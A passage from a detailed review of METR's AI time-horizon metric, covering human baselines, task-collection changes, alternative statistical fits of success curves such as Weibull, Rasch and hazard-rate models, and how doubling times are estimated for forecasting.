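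| Period | Doublings, as published | Doubling time, as published | Doubling time if Opus 4.5's horizon is halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 to Opus 4.5 (81 months) | 13.2 | 6.1 months | 6.6 months |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5 (9 months) | 2.4 | 3.7 months | 6.4 months |

The correction changes the long-run doubling time by only 8%. But over the nine months of 2025, it removes one of the 2.4 doublings, so progress in those months no longer looks faster than over the whole period. Tom Cunningham, who works at METR, has raised this problem with its researchers. Most of the longer tasks have no baselines, so METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025. Progress could also have sped up more than the published horizons suggest.

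A comparison in the 2025 study suggests how large such a distortion could be. Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from open-source software, using estimates of how long each task would take an engineer who knows the code. Horizons doubled about every 70 days on this benchmark, compared with 143 days for models from 2024 on METR's own tasks. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the estimates may be too low, especially for easier tasks, because an outsider needs time to understand the code even when the fix is small. If so, the weaker models' horizons are too short, which makes horizons appear to grow faster than they do.

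Changes to the collection of tasks can have a similar effect. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53 for Time Horizon 1.1, released in January 2026. Of the updated tasks, 26 got new human times. The horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, but the one since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no strict rule for choosing them.

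### Whose time, and for what kind of work

A task takes some people much longer than others. Kwa and colleagues tested this on a small set of changes that METR needed to make to its own software. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The AIs' success rates were about what the contractors' times predicted, but worse than the maintainers' times did. On this kind of work, a model with a two-hour horizon would have about a 50% chance of completing a job that takes a maintainer between 7 and 24 minutes.

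The anchor is therefore the time a skilled outsider takes. This is reasonable, since an AI also starts without knowing the project. But the difference between an outsider and an insider matters a lot to an employer who wants to know which of its experienced engineers' tasks an AI could do.

Within METR's collection, human time predicts AI success well on average. Kwa and colleagues found that the logarithm of human time accounted for about 80% of the variation in tasks' average success rates across all models. The relation is not perfectly even. Success rates jump between the SWAA questions and the HCAST tasks, and Nguyen and Fithian found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AIs.

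Human time is a much worse guide for comparing different kinds of work. METR applied its method to other fields in 2025 and found that horizons grew exponentially there too, but from very different levels. Horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software, while those for visual computer use were far shorter, partly because the models perceived the screen poorly. METR also puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes, while the same model's horizon in software was about two hours.

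Such gaps are not surprising. A person finds a button on a screen in a moment only because human vision is so good, and the models lacked that ability. Human time can therefore put tasks within a field in roughly the right order without showing how tasks in different fields compare. METR expects horizons for all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. Forecasting when AIs will do a particular kind of work requires a horizon measured on that kind of work.

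SWE-Lancer, the benchmark on which price failed to predict success, is a harder case because its tasks are software jobs. It contains about 1,400 jobs from the freelance site Upwork, which paid more than $1 million in total, or roughly $700 each. Clients may set prices that have little to do with the hours needed, in which case the result is not evidence against human time. Alternatively, hours may also fail to predict success on real freelance work, which would be a serious problem for METR's method. Timing people on a sample of the jobs would help decide between these explanations. In either case, an outside unit that seems sensible may be useless for forecasting. If models succeed as often on expensive jobs as on cheap ones, the success curve is flat and doesn't cross 50% at any price.

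Data from inside AI companies suggest another gap, between benchmark tasks and everyday work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google published about how their staff use AI. At a success rate of 80%, the METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

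Naam's comparison is indirect, because its METR-style horizons are converted from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and four months is a short time to measure a growth rate. But the direction of the gap agrees with METR's own research, which found that AIs do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program scores it. People who delegate work usually want more than a program can check, such as code that colleagues can read and maintain.

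### Too few long tasks

Time Horizon 1.1 contains more than twice as many long tasks as the original collection, but METR has timed people on fewer of them:

| | Original collection | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Those with timed human baselines | 6 | 5 |

The lengths of the other 26 long tasks are estimates.

The extra tasks made the measurements more precise for a while. With the original tasks, the upper limit of Opus 4.5's confidence interval was 4.4 times its estimated horizon, and METR reported that the new tasks reduced this to 2.3 times. Three weeks after releasing the new version, METR added Opus 4.6, whose upper limit of 66 hours was 5.5 times its estimate, higher than the 4.4 times that the new tasks were meant to reduce.

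We can find the limit of a model's ability only if it fails some tasks. A model with a one-hour horizon fails most eight-hour tasks, and these failures rule out a horizon of 20 hours. Opus 4.6 failed too few long tasks to set a clear upper limit. Cotra counts 19 software engineering tasks in the collection that are estimated to take more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four of them reliably. Its estimated horizon could be 12 hours or 40 depending on a handful of tasks, and nobody has timed a person on most of them.

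#### Opus 4.6 without the public tasks

METR keeps most of its 228 tasks private so that developers cannot train models on them, but 34 are public. When METR recalculated the horizons without the public tasks, the 50% horizon changed by no more than 5% to 10% for most models. For Opus 4.6, it fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes.

The difference came almost entirely from RE-Bench, whose five tasks in the collection are all public and all take eight hours. On four of them, Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0%, 25%, 25% and 50% of its attempts. Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% of its attempts on one and in all of them on the other three. These results naturally raise the suspicion that Opus 4.6 had seen the public tasks in training. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of them, and simple checks by METR found no sign that the model had memorised the RE-Bench tasks.

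RE-Bench tasks involve improving a program or a model, and Opus 4.6 is especially good at this kind of work in other tests too. METR therefore concludes that Opus 4.6's high scores were probably legitimate, and that the drop shows how much a few tasks can affect a horizon. A collection with more optimisation tasks would have given Opus 4.6 a horizon longer than 12 hours, and one with none would have given it a shorter horizon. Both would have been reasonable collections of software tasks, so the drop doesn't make seven hours the correct figure.

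#### The 16-hour limit

METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December 2025 to February 2026, already calls the new collection nearly saturated. On 8 May 2026, just over three months after releasing the collection, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results, along with its warning about measurements above 16 hours. Above that level, METR can still tell that a model's horizon is long, but not how long, so two models' horizons could differ by a factor of two without METR being able to detect it.

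Forecasters need good measurements of the newest models to tell whether a trend is continuing, but a saturated task collection measures those models worst. METR's evidence is therefore strongest for older models.

### Why long tasks are expensive

Longer tasks would solve the problem, but timing people on them is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that two baselines for each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours of specialists' time. That is more than METR's entire 2025 study used, and it would easily cost over $1 million, not counting task design. If half of the attempts failed, as they did on the longer tasks in 2025, getting two successful baselines per task could take nearly twice as many hours.

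Human baselines also keep getting more expensive, because their cost is roughly proportional to the length of the task. If horizons double every few months, the cost of keeping the same number of tasks ahead of the models doubles just as often. METR says it mostly builds tasks that current models can't do but may be able to do in one or two years, so each collection is soon out of date.

Timing people on long tasks is expensive, and recruiting them is also hard. Few people have the skill to finish a difficult task that takes weeks, and those who do are used to working with AI. When METR repeated its study of how much AI speeds up software developers, some developers refused to take part or held back tasks that they expected AI to speed up. METR now considers the method unreliable for this reason. Anyone timing people on a month of work without AI has to recruit from the same population, and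 those who agree may not be typical.

Benchmarks made of automatically scored tasks also tend to overstate how well models do on other tasks, because AI companies train their models on large numbers of problems that a program can check. To avoid this, METR would have to build tasks more realistic than the companies' own training problems, and it says doing so is hard.

#### Whether month-long tasks exist

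The unit also works less well for long tasks. METR wants tasks that can't be split into independent parts, but Cotra points out that long projects are much easier to split than short ones. Several people can't usefully work together on a simple bug fix, because each step depends on what the last one revealed. Writing a simple browser game in a day also involves many small decisions that depend on each other. But a company with a month of work to do on an online shop can give the checkout to one person and stock management to another, which is usually the fastest way to finish. Work that takes years nearly always involves a team and intermediate goals.

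If every long project were just a set of shorter tasks, AIs that could reliably complete tasks of, say, 80 hours could complete projects of any size, with some dividing up the work and others doing the parts. We would then learn little from measuring horizons longer than 80 hours. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because people on a long project benefit from understanding the whole project. Dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might itself take two months. But it may work for a surprisingly large share of software projects, since AIs are cheap and can keep far more detailed records than people do.

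In its note on the limits of the metric, METR observes that people usually do months of work in collaboration with others, while its tasks involve no exchange with another person. A three-year horizon might therefore mean that an AI could replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager, or someone who works entirely alone. METR says there is no right answer, because its tasks don't distinguish between the two cases. The one-month horizon that Kwa and colleagues forecast is clearer, but it is still more than five times as long as any task in the collection.

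### Substitutes for timing people

The cheapest substitute for timing people is to have an AI estimate how long a task would take them. Researchers could calibrate the AI on tasks people have already finished, then use it on new ones. Its estimates might be no less accurate than the human estimates METR uses now, which are often wrong by a factor of two or more.

Almost all of the timed tasks are short, so an AI judge would have to extrapolate to long ones, and it could be wrong in the same direction on all of them. As the example of Opus 4.5 showed, this kind of error can create or hide an acceleration. With an AI judge, researchers would therefore need fewer human baselines, but they would still have to time people on some long tasks to find out whether the judge was biased.

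Cotra describes a proposal from a colleague at METR to measure a task by the calendar time a large team would need to finish it. A project that is easy to split would then count as short, even if it involved years of work in total, while a problem that one person has to think through would still count as long. This handles easily split projects well and keeps time as the unit. But timing a whole team costs even more than timing one person, so most of these times would also have to be estimated.

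Researchers could also measure tasks by the combined cost of the human and AI labour they require. People could then work with AI as they normally do, and an expert's hour would count for more than a beginner's. But AI labour of a given quality keeps getting cheaper, so the same task would have a different value each year. Forecasters would have to correct for this, and would lose the main advantage of measuring in human time, which stays the same when the models change.

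Another approach is to use long tasks that are easy to score. MirrorCode, a benchmark by Epoch AI and METR, asks AIs to recreate complex programs in a different programming language without seeing the original code. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), current agents can complete MirrorCode tasks that would take people weeks. These lengths are also estimates, since nobody has obtained human baselines for them.

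Adding results on extremely well-specified tasks to METR's existing trend would be a mistake. In March 2026, when the best measured horizon was about 12 hours, Cotra thought that agents already had horizons of more than 100 hours on extremely well-specified software tasks, such as writing a C compiler. On these tasks, the AI can find out at every step whether it has gone wrong. If METR had added many of them at the long end of its collection, measured horizons would have jumped without any change in the models.

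### The longer tasks of November 2026

METR's November 2026 update extends the measurements past the old limit of 16 hours, at which the earlier task collection became unreliable. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, or roughly 40 hours. That is longer than any task in the earlier collection.

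Newsroom America describes the lengths of the added tasks as estimates. If METR has timed people on few of them, the tasks let it measure more capable models again, but with a somewhat less accurate anchor. The title of Kinniment and colleagues' paper mentions both rapid improvement and the growing difficulty of measurement, and an appendix covers how they estimated difficulty and timed people.

The update also includes work that depends on judgement, where the time a person needs may not be what makes a task hard. In one test, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, although a person might read and score a short one in minutes. The same models complete programming tasks that take people days.

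## Statistical reanalysis of the success curves

METR measures the length of each task by timing people on it. To turn an AI's successes and failures into a horizon, METR also has to choose the shape of the curve it fits to them. During 2026, several researchers refitted METR's published run data with other shapes. Their 50% horizons mostly agree to within a factor of two, but their estimates for very high success rates can differ by a factor of 20.

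### What a smooth curve contributes

A fitted curve uses every attempt at every task, so two-minute tasks and ten-hour tasks both affect the number it produces. If METR instead reported only the longest task that an AI completes in every attempt, that number would depend on one or two tasks. It would stay the same while the AI improved at everything else, then jump when the AI mastered one more task.

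The horizon can also move before any single task changes from failure to success. If an AI with a slope of 1 doubles its horizon from one hour to two, its success rate rises from 80% to 89% on 15-minute tasks, from 50% to 67% on one-hour tasks, and from 20% to 33% on four-hour tasks, which it still usually fails.

Success on real tasks changes less gradually than in this example. If an AI's attempts at a task were independent, each succeeding with the probability that the curve gives, the AI would succeed every time or fail every time on about 60% of tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found that the actual figure was 83%. Much of the curve's smoothness therefore comes from differences between tasks of the same length. The horizon still moves gradually because AIs become able to do different tasks at different times. But this requires many different tasks at each length, and extra attempts at the same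 tasks add little.

### Which curve to fit

For METR's March 2026 note on modelling assumptions, Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with the organization, tried eleven alternatives to the standard fit. One gave every AI's curve the same slope, and another capped the success rate at 99.5%, since even people fail at trivial tasks about once in 100 to 200 attempts. Others used a Weibull curve, which engineers use to describe how long parts last before they fail. Barry also tried methods that assume almost nothing about the curve's shape, such as averaging the success rates of all tasks within a factor of two of a given length.

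For Claude Opus 4.6, estimates from the reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and 2 for the 80% horizon. Estimates for most other AIs varied less, because those AIs failed enough long tasks to constrain their curves. The table compares four of the fits, with and without METR's rough correction for errors in human times. The uncorrected values in the last three rows are derived from the corrected values and METR's percentage changes.

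| Curve for Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | 50% horizon, corrected | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, own slope (METR's standard) | 12.0 hours | 7.6 hours | 70 minutes |
| Logistic, capped at 99.5% | 11.2 hours | 7.1 hours | 77 minutes |
| Weibull | 11.2 hours | 6.8 hours | 68 minutes |
| Logistic, shared slope | 8.4 hours | 7.9 hours | 96 minutes |

The correction brings the four estimates of the 50% horizon much closer together.

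Barry tested how well each curve predicts by leaving out one family of similar tasks at a time, fitting the curve to the rest and predicting the results on the missing family. The curve with a slope shared across AIs had the lowest error on both measures. The standard logistic and Weibull curves did about equally well, slightly behind it. Each AI's own slope is so hard to estimate from about 230 tasks that using it makes predictions worse.

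With a shared slope, every AI's 80% horizon is the same fraction of its 50% horizon, about a fifth based on the figures for Opus 4.6, so the two horizons must double at the same rate. METR found that they also do so when each AI has its own slope. This is weaker evidence than two independent measurements would be, because one two-parameter curve produces both horizons, as METR points out in a January 2026 note on the metric's limits. An AI that improves only on tasks near its 20% horizon can therefore even get a shorter 80% horizon.

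#### Why better results can shorten a horizon

Barry also changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded in every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes. The altered results are strictly better than the real ones, yet the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours.

The standard method chooses the curve that makes the observed results most probable, so it heavily penalises confident predictions that turn out wrong. Suppose an AI succeeds at nine of ten very easy tasks. A steep curve that predicts 99.9% success on each gives these results a probability of about 0.1%, while a flatter curve that predicts 90% gives them about 4%. A few failures on easy tasks, perhaps for reasons unrelated to task length, can therefore flatten the whole curve.

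The flatter curve still has to match the results on tasks of a few hours, where there is plenty of data. For Opus 4.6, the curves before and after Barry's change cross at about five and a half hours, where both give a success rate a little above 60%. Beyond that point, the flatter curve falls more slowly and reaches 50% at a longer task length. Few tasks are long enough to show that it falls too slowly. The same change made little difference for AIs with shorter horizons, which have plenty of tasks on both sides of the 50% point.

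A mistake in METR's own calculations had a similar effect. Until March 2026, METR's fitting program included a penalty on steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too flat. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent AIs by up to 20% and raised those of the weakest AIs, which had been too short.

The January note recommends a more flexible curve that can only fall as tasks get longer, but METR had too few tasks to fit one reliably for each AI. When Barry tried separate flexible curves, they predicted less well than the shared-slope logistic curve.

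### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

Nguyen and Fithian solved this problem by fitting one flexible curve for all AIs together. They used METR's 228 tasks and 26 AIs, and took the shared-slope logistic curve as their baseline because it predicted better than METR's standard method on all but one of their measures. The baseline assumes that difficulty for AIs rises in proportion to the logarithm of human time. Their Model 1 replaces this straight line with a spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces:

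log-odds of success = α − β f(log₂ t)

Here t is the human time, α is the AI's ability, β is the shared slope, and f converts human time into difficulty for AIs. The function f can be nonlinear but never decreases as t increases.

Model 2 also allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty. It is an item response model that uses human time to help predict difficulty. Each task's difficulty is the sum of f(log₂ t), an amount shared by its family, and an amount specific to the task. Nguyen and Fithian average over this variation to get the success rate at a given length. Because repeated attempts at a task tend to have the same result, Model 2 treats six identical results as much less evidence than six independent ones.

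Both models beat the baseline on all twelve measures of prediction error, calculated on task families left out of the fit. One measure tests the 50% horizon directly by counting how often an AI fails at tasks shorter than its estimated horizon or succeeds at longer ones. Most of the improvement came from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mainly from the GPT-4 era. For individual AIs, most of the differences are too uncertain to provide much evidence, so the evidence comes from the pooled results. For the strongest AIs, the new curves almost coincide with the baseline.

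The curves differ most between 2 and 30 minutes, where f is nearly flat. Tasks in this range are about equally hard for AIs, whatever their length. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the revised horizons in this range fall outside METR's original 95% confidence intervals.

Nguyen and Fithian don't explain the flat stretch, but one possible cause, which nobody has tested, is how human completion times were measured. Kwa and colleagues reviewed recordings of 50 human attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. A 12-minute task might therefore differ from a 6-minute one mainly in the length of its instructions, which hardly matters to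 an AI.

#### Time horizons or Rasch abilities

Model 2 also gives each AI an ability, α, which resembles the ability in Rasch's model, where equal steps in ability are equal steps in log-odds. Nguyen and Fithian rescaled these abilities with two constants and compared them with METR's published horizons on a logarithmic scale. The two matched almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.996, and visibly more closely than METR's horizons matched Model 2's own horizons.

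The difference comes from how the two methods use f. METR's straight line ignores the flat stretch. This has little effect on an AI's fitted ability, which depends on its results on every task. It has a larger effect on the horizon, because METR has to convert ability back into human time to calculate it. A correct conversion would spread the horizons of AIs with similar abilities across the range from 2 to 30 minutes, but the straight line keeps them close together.

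Nguyen and Fithian conclude that if f really bends, METR's numbers are good measurements of Rasch ability but shouldn't strictly be called time horizons. The trend would remain mostly informative, because a straight line on METR's plot would mean that ability in log-odds has risen steadily, whatever the exact relation between minutes and difficulty. But predicting when AIs will complete month-long tasks still requires knowing that relation at lengths where there are no tasks yet.

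### A recipe for anchoring a capability

Nguyen and Fithian describe the time horizon as one case of a general method, which they call capability anchoring. It could use any outside measurement of tasks in place of human time, and has three steps:

1. Estimate the difficulty of every task and the ability of every AI from their successes and failures.
2. Fit a function that converts the outside measurement into difficulty.
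3. For each AI, find the difficulty at which it succeeds half the time, and convert this back into the units of the outside measurement.

METR's method does the first two steps at once and assumes a straight line for the second. Nguyen and Fithian did the steps one at a time, with a Rasch model and a spline, and their predictions were nearly as good as those of Models 1 and 2.

Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) independently used the same idea in *BRIDGE*. They estimated difficulties from results on several benchmarks, then compared them with human times on METR's original 170 tasks. A linear fit between difficulty and the logarithm of human time had an R² of 0.81, and each additional unit of difficulty corresponded to 2.26 times as much human time. The resulting horizons doubled about every six months, close to METR's figure.

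This doesn't contradict the flat stretch, because a straight line can fit METR's whole range of task lengths well and still miss a bend in the middle. Liu and colleagues also use their line to estimate human times for tasks that nobody has timed, and the bend matters more there. If two-minute and 30-minute tasks are equally hard for AIs, the AIs' success rates on a new task can't show whether it would take a human two minutes or 30.

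#### Five questions about an anchor

The recipe always produces a number, whether or not the outside measurement has much to do with difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian therefore give a checklist for construct validity, which means that a number measures the ability people take it to measure:

1. Do the tasks represent the real work that people have in mind?
2. Are one number for each AI and one for each task enough to predict success?
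3. Does the outside measurement have an objective meaning that is the same for every task and captures something of interest, and is it accurate?
4. Does it predict how difficult the tasks are for AIs? (Predictiveness)
5. Does an equal step in it mean an equal step in difficulty everywhere on the scale? (Comparability)

Most criticism of the time horizon concerns the first three questions. Nguyen and Fithian assume the answer to each is yes and study the other two.

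When human time predicts success only weakly, a small difference in success rate can produce a large difference in horizon. Suppose that AI A's success rate falls from 50% on two-minute tasks to 47% on 30-minute tasks, while AI B's falls from 53% to 50%. B's horizon is then 30 minutes, 15 times A's horizon of 2 minutes, although B's success rate is only three percentage points higher at every length in between. Human time predicts difficulty well on METR's software tasks as a whole. But it was only weakly related to success when METR tried the method on video-understanding tasks, and METR concluded that the metric wasn't sound there. Nguyen and Fithian also cite a study by Mertens and colleagues that found the same weak relationship across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

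Comparability can fail even when predictiveness is good overall. On METR's plot, the step from a 4-minute horizon to a 15-minute one looks the same as the step from 4 hours to 15 hours. But in Nguyen and Fithian's fit, AIs with 4-minute and 15-minute horizons have similar success rates on tasks of every length from 15 seconds to 16 hours. Elsewhere on the scale, a step of that size corresponds to a much larger difference in success rates.

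The reanalysis suggests plotting each task's estimated difficulty against its human time, and each AI's success rate at several fixed task lengths against its release date. Where human time stops predicting difficulty, the first plot flattens and the curves for different lengths bunch together on the second. METR's standard plot can't show either pattern because its formula assumes a straight line.

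These checks will matter more as METR adds longer tasks, because difficulty may not keep rising at the same rate beyond 30 hours. If difficulty stayed flat between one week and one month, a small gain in ability would carry an AI across that whole range, and even correctly measured horizons would suddenly seem to grow faster. If difficulty rose steeply instead, their growth would seem to slow. Nguyen and Fithian add that human time may not be the best outside measurement in other fields, such as robotics.

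### A typical task or a random one

Variation in difficulty among tasks of the same length also makes the 80% horizon ambiguous. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted an item response model that includes this variation and distinguished two meanings of 80% success. It could mean that an AI has an 80% chance of completing a task of average difficulty for its length, or an 80% chance of completing a task picked at random from all tasks of that length. Moss calls the second the marginal definition.

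For example, suppose an AI has an 80% chance (odds of 4 to 1) on a typical one-hour task. Suppose also that a third of one-hour tasks are typical, a third are easier, with odds ten times as good, and a third are harder, with odds ten times as bad. The AI's chances are then 80%, 98% and 29%, which average only 69%. The hard tasks lower its chances by 51 points, while the easy ones raise them by only 18, because a success rate can't exceed 100%. To average 80%, the AI needs shorter tasks. If its chance on a typical task is 50%, the three chances are 50%, 91% and 9%, so the gains and losses cancel out and the two definitions agree.

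Moss found that the 80% horizon differed by about a factor of ten or more depending on whether it was defined for a typical task or a random one. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had reported 15 minutes, while Moss's model gave 21 minutes for a typical task and 0.8 minutes for a random one. Moss argued that METR's figures described typical tasks and so overstated what AIs could reliably do.

METR's Thomas Kwa replied under the post that METR's method is closer to the marginal definition. METR fits its curve to all attempts at all tasks, without calculating an average difficulty for each length, so hard tasks that lower the success rate at one hour also lower the curve. Barry agreed that METR's standard method should give results close to the marginal definition. Moss accepted that it was wrong to describe METR's figures as typical, but doubted that they were properly marginal either.

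METR is right that the standard curve estimates the average success rate over all tasks of a given length, and Nguyen and Fithian define the horizon using the same average. But the definition alone doesn't settle how long the horizons are. Barry's statistical model, which also used this marginal definition, gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for the strongest recent AIs, while Moss's were many times shorter.

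Barry suggested that the difference comes from tasks that nobody completed under timed conditions. Moss's model treats errors in METR's estimates of how long those tasks take as real differences in difficulty, and this added variation shortens the marginal horizon. Barry estimated the variation separately for tasks with human times and used only those tasks to calculate the horizons. An 80% horizon therefore depends heavily on how much of the scatter in the data is error, which is hard to measure. The growth rate is less sensitive to this, and Moss's estimate of the doubling time, 4.3 months, is close to METR's for the same period.

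### Whether AI agents have a half-life

METR's logistic curve describes how success falls with length without explaining why. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation. Suppose that an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, measured in human time. Its success rate then falls like the number of atoms in a radioactive sample:

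p = (1/2)^(t/h)

The 50% horizon, h, is the agent's half-life. In survival analysis, the statistics of how long things last, the hazard is the chance of failing in the next moment, given success so far. In Ord's account, the hazard is constant.

This would happen if a long task consisted of many steps, all of which had to succeed, and the agent couldn't recover from mistakes. It would also explain why an AI that can do a day's work may be unable to do two days' work. Doubling a task's length would square the probability of success, so an AI with a 50% chance of completing one day's work would have a 25% chance of completing two.

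The formula also links the horizons at different success rates. The 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon is about a seventh of it and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had measured an 80% horizon of about a quarter of the 50% horizon, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. The constant-hazard curve seemed to fit METR's data roughly as well as the logistic one, and it needs one number per AI instead of two. But it fit people less well. People succeeded at about half of the tasks that take 1.5 hours, so a constant hazard predicts about 6% at 12 hours, but their actual success rate was above 20%.

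#### Evidence for a declining hazard

Hamilton (2026) tested the idea with a Weibull curve:

p = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

Here s sets the time scale, and κ determines how the hazard changes during the task. When κ is 1, the hazard is constant and the curve is the same as Ord's. When κ is below 1, the hazard falls as the task goes on, so an agent that has got through the first hour is less likely to fail in the second than it was in the first. Hamilton found κ below 1 for every AI, with values between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best AIs and about 0.37 for people.

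Ord accepted this result in February 2026 in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. He was persuaded by finding κ significantly below 1 for every AI, rather than by the better fit, because a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. Since κ is lower for people, on very long tasks they would do better than an AI with the same 50% horizon, and on very short tasks they would do worse.

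Hamilton also found that κ was almost unrelated to an AI's capability, while the overall level of the hazard was much lower among more capable AIs. If κ stays the same, horizons at every success rate grow by the same factor, so a doubling time measured at 50% also applies at 80% or 99%. The levels of those horizons, however, depend on which curve is fitted. Hamilton compared the Weibull curve with METR's logistic curve, and each fitted better for seven of the AIs. But according to Ord, the Weibull curve puts the 99% horizon at a twentieth of the logistic estimate.

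The choice of curve makes a large difference to the 99% horizon, even for a single model. An AI with a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a constant hazard would have a 99% horizon of about 10 minutes. The logistic curve that METR fitted to Opus 4.6 gives a 99% horizon of about 20 seconds. METR publishes no 99% horizons, and estimates that measuring them would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were impossible to complete, no AI could score above 98%, and every 99% horizon would come out as zero.

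#### What success curves cannot show

METR's curve compares agents' results on different tasks, some short and some long, rather than following agents through a task. This leaves a gap in the evidence for a declining hazard. Ord had already noticed this gap in a footnote to the 2025 paper.

Suppose that, at every task length, an AI has a half-life of one hour on half of the tasks and eight hours on the other half. The hazard is constant within each task. The AI's average success rate is 71% on one-hour tasks, 55% on two-hour tasks, 38% on four-hour tasks and 25% on eight-hour tasks. If we read these figures as the chance that a single attempt survives to each hour, its chance of getting through the next hour rises from 71% in the first hour to about 90% per hour between hours four and eight. The hazard seems to fall only because the successes on long tasks come almost entirely from the easier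 group.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, November 2026) proved that success curves alone can't show whether the hazard within a task rises, falls or stays constant. The proof uses a model in which each task has its own level of difficulty. In that model, a logistic curve with a slope of 0.8 can come from tasks whose hazard falls slowly, stays constant or rises steeply, depending on how much the tasks differ in difficulty. All three cases produce exactly the same curve, so measuring it more precisely wouldn't distinguish them. A constant hazard in every task is compatible with a logistic slope of 1 or less, and also with a Weibull curve with κ below 1, which is what Hamilton found.

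Repeated attempts contain the missing information. Let k describe the hazard within a single task, as κ does for the whole collection, and let Z be the difficulty of that task. The probability of success in one attempt is exp(−Z(t/s)^k). Squaring it gives the probability that two attempts both succeed:

exp(−2Z(t/s)^k) = exp(−Z(2^(1/k) t/s)^k)

Two successes at a task of length t are therefore as likely as one success at an equally difficult task 2^(1/k) times as long. If the hazard is constant, k is 1, so the curve for two successes lies one doubling to the left of the curve for one. The gap is smaller if the hazard rises within tasks and larger if it falls.

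Zhao measured this gap in METR's data. An infrastructure fault could make the results of attempts launched together more alike, so Zhao also compared only attempts from different batches. For the five strongest AIs in METR's first data release, every 95% interval was below one doubling. GPT-5's gap, for example, was 0.30 doublings, with an interval of 0.12 to 0.54. No AI in either release had an interval entirely above one doubling in any of the main analyses. So Zhao found no evidence that the hazard falls within tasks, and some evidence that it rises for these five AIs.

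That evidence is fragile because it depends on which attempts are compared. In METR's second release, three of the five strongest AIs with enough data had intervals below one doubling when Zhao compared attempts from different batches, but none of the ten strongest did when Zhao used all pairs of attempts on tasks that people had completed under timed conditions. The method also assumes that difficulty varies equally among short and long tasks, and that a two-hour task behaves like the first two hours of a four-hour one. Without the second assumption, a small gap could mean that difficulty for AIs grows faster than human time.

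To choose between these explanations, researchers would have to run the same task at several lengths, for example by stopping it at different points. Studies that follow agents step by step come closer to this, but their results are mixed. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) compared success on short and long tasks in 23,392 runs with ten AI models. Qwen3 30B's success rate fell from 76% on short tasks to 22% on tasks about four times as long, whereas a constant chance of failure per step would predict 33%. The study attributes the larger drop to agents that persist in early mistakes instead of recovering. But the average over all ten models fell only from 76% to 51%, a smaller drop than a constant chance of failure would predict. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that the hazard rises as agents work, and that their success can collapse within as few as 16 self-chosen steps.

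## Trend fits and the record of forecasts

A success curve gives the horizon of a single model. To forecast, we also need to know how horizons change from one model to the next, which METR summarises as a doubling time.

### How METR fits a doubling time

METR fits its trend line to the models that were state of the art when they came out:

log₂ h = a + b·d

Here h is a model's horizon, d is its release date in days, and b is the number of doublings per day, so the doubling time is 1/b days. For example, a slope of 0.0051 doublings per day means one doubling every 196 days. Because the regression uses logarithms, a horizon twice as long as the line predicts is the same size of error whether the horizon is two seconds or two hours.

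Release dates enter the calculation only at this point, so the method does not guarantee exponential growth. If every new model had added ten minutes to the horizon, the points on the logarithmic plot would have levelled off.

*How to game the METR plot*, an essay from December 2025, disputes this, arguing that the straight line follows almost automatically from the logistic formula. As evidence, it recovers much the same line from each model's overall success rate, ignoring which tasks the model solved and assuming one slope for all models.

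In the comments, a METR researcher replaced the logistic curve with a deliberately crude one, and the growth was still exponential. Another commenter got a similar trend with local regression, which assumes very little about the curve's shape. The METR researcher thinks the trend arises because the logarithms of METR's task lengths are spread fairly evenly and models' overall scores have risen at a fairly steady rate.

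Some arithmetic supports this explanation. Tasks from one second to 30 hours cover about 17 doublings, so if the tasks were spread evenly across those doublings, each doubling would be worth about 6% of the total score. Lewis found the same figure in METR's results. METR's choice of task spacing did not determine how fast models would get through the tasks. If horizons had grown by a fixed number of minutes each year, each further 6% would have taken about twice as long as the one before.

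### The estimates and what they imply

METR published these doubling times in January 2026, with 95% confidence intervals for some of them:

| Models released | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 |
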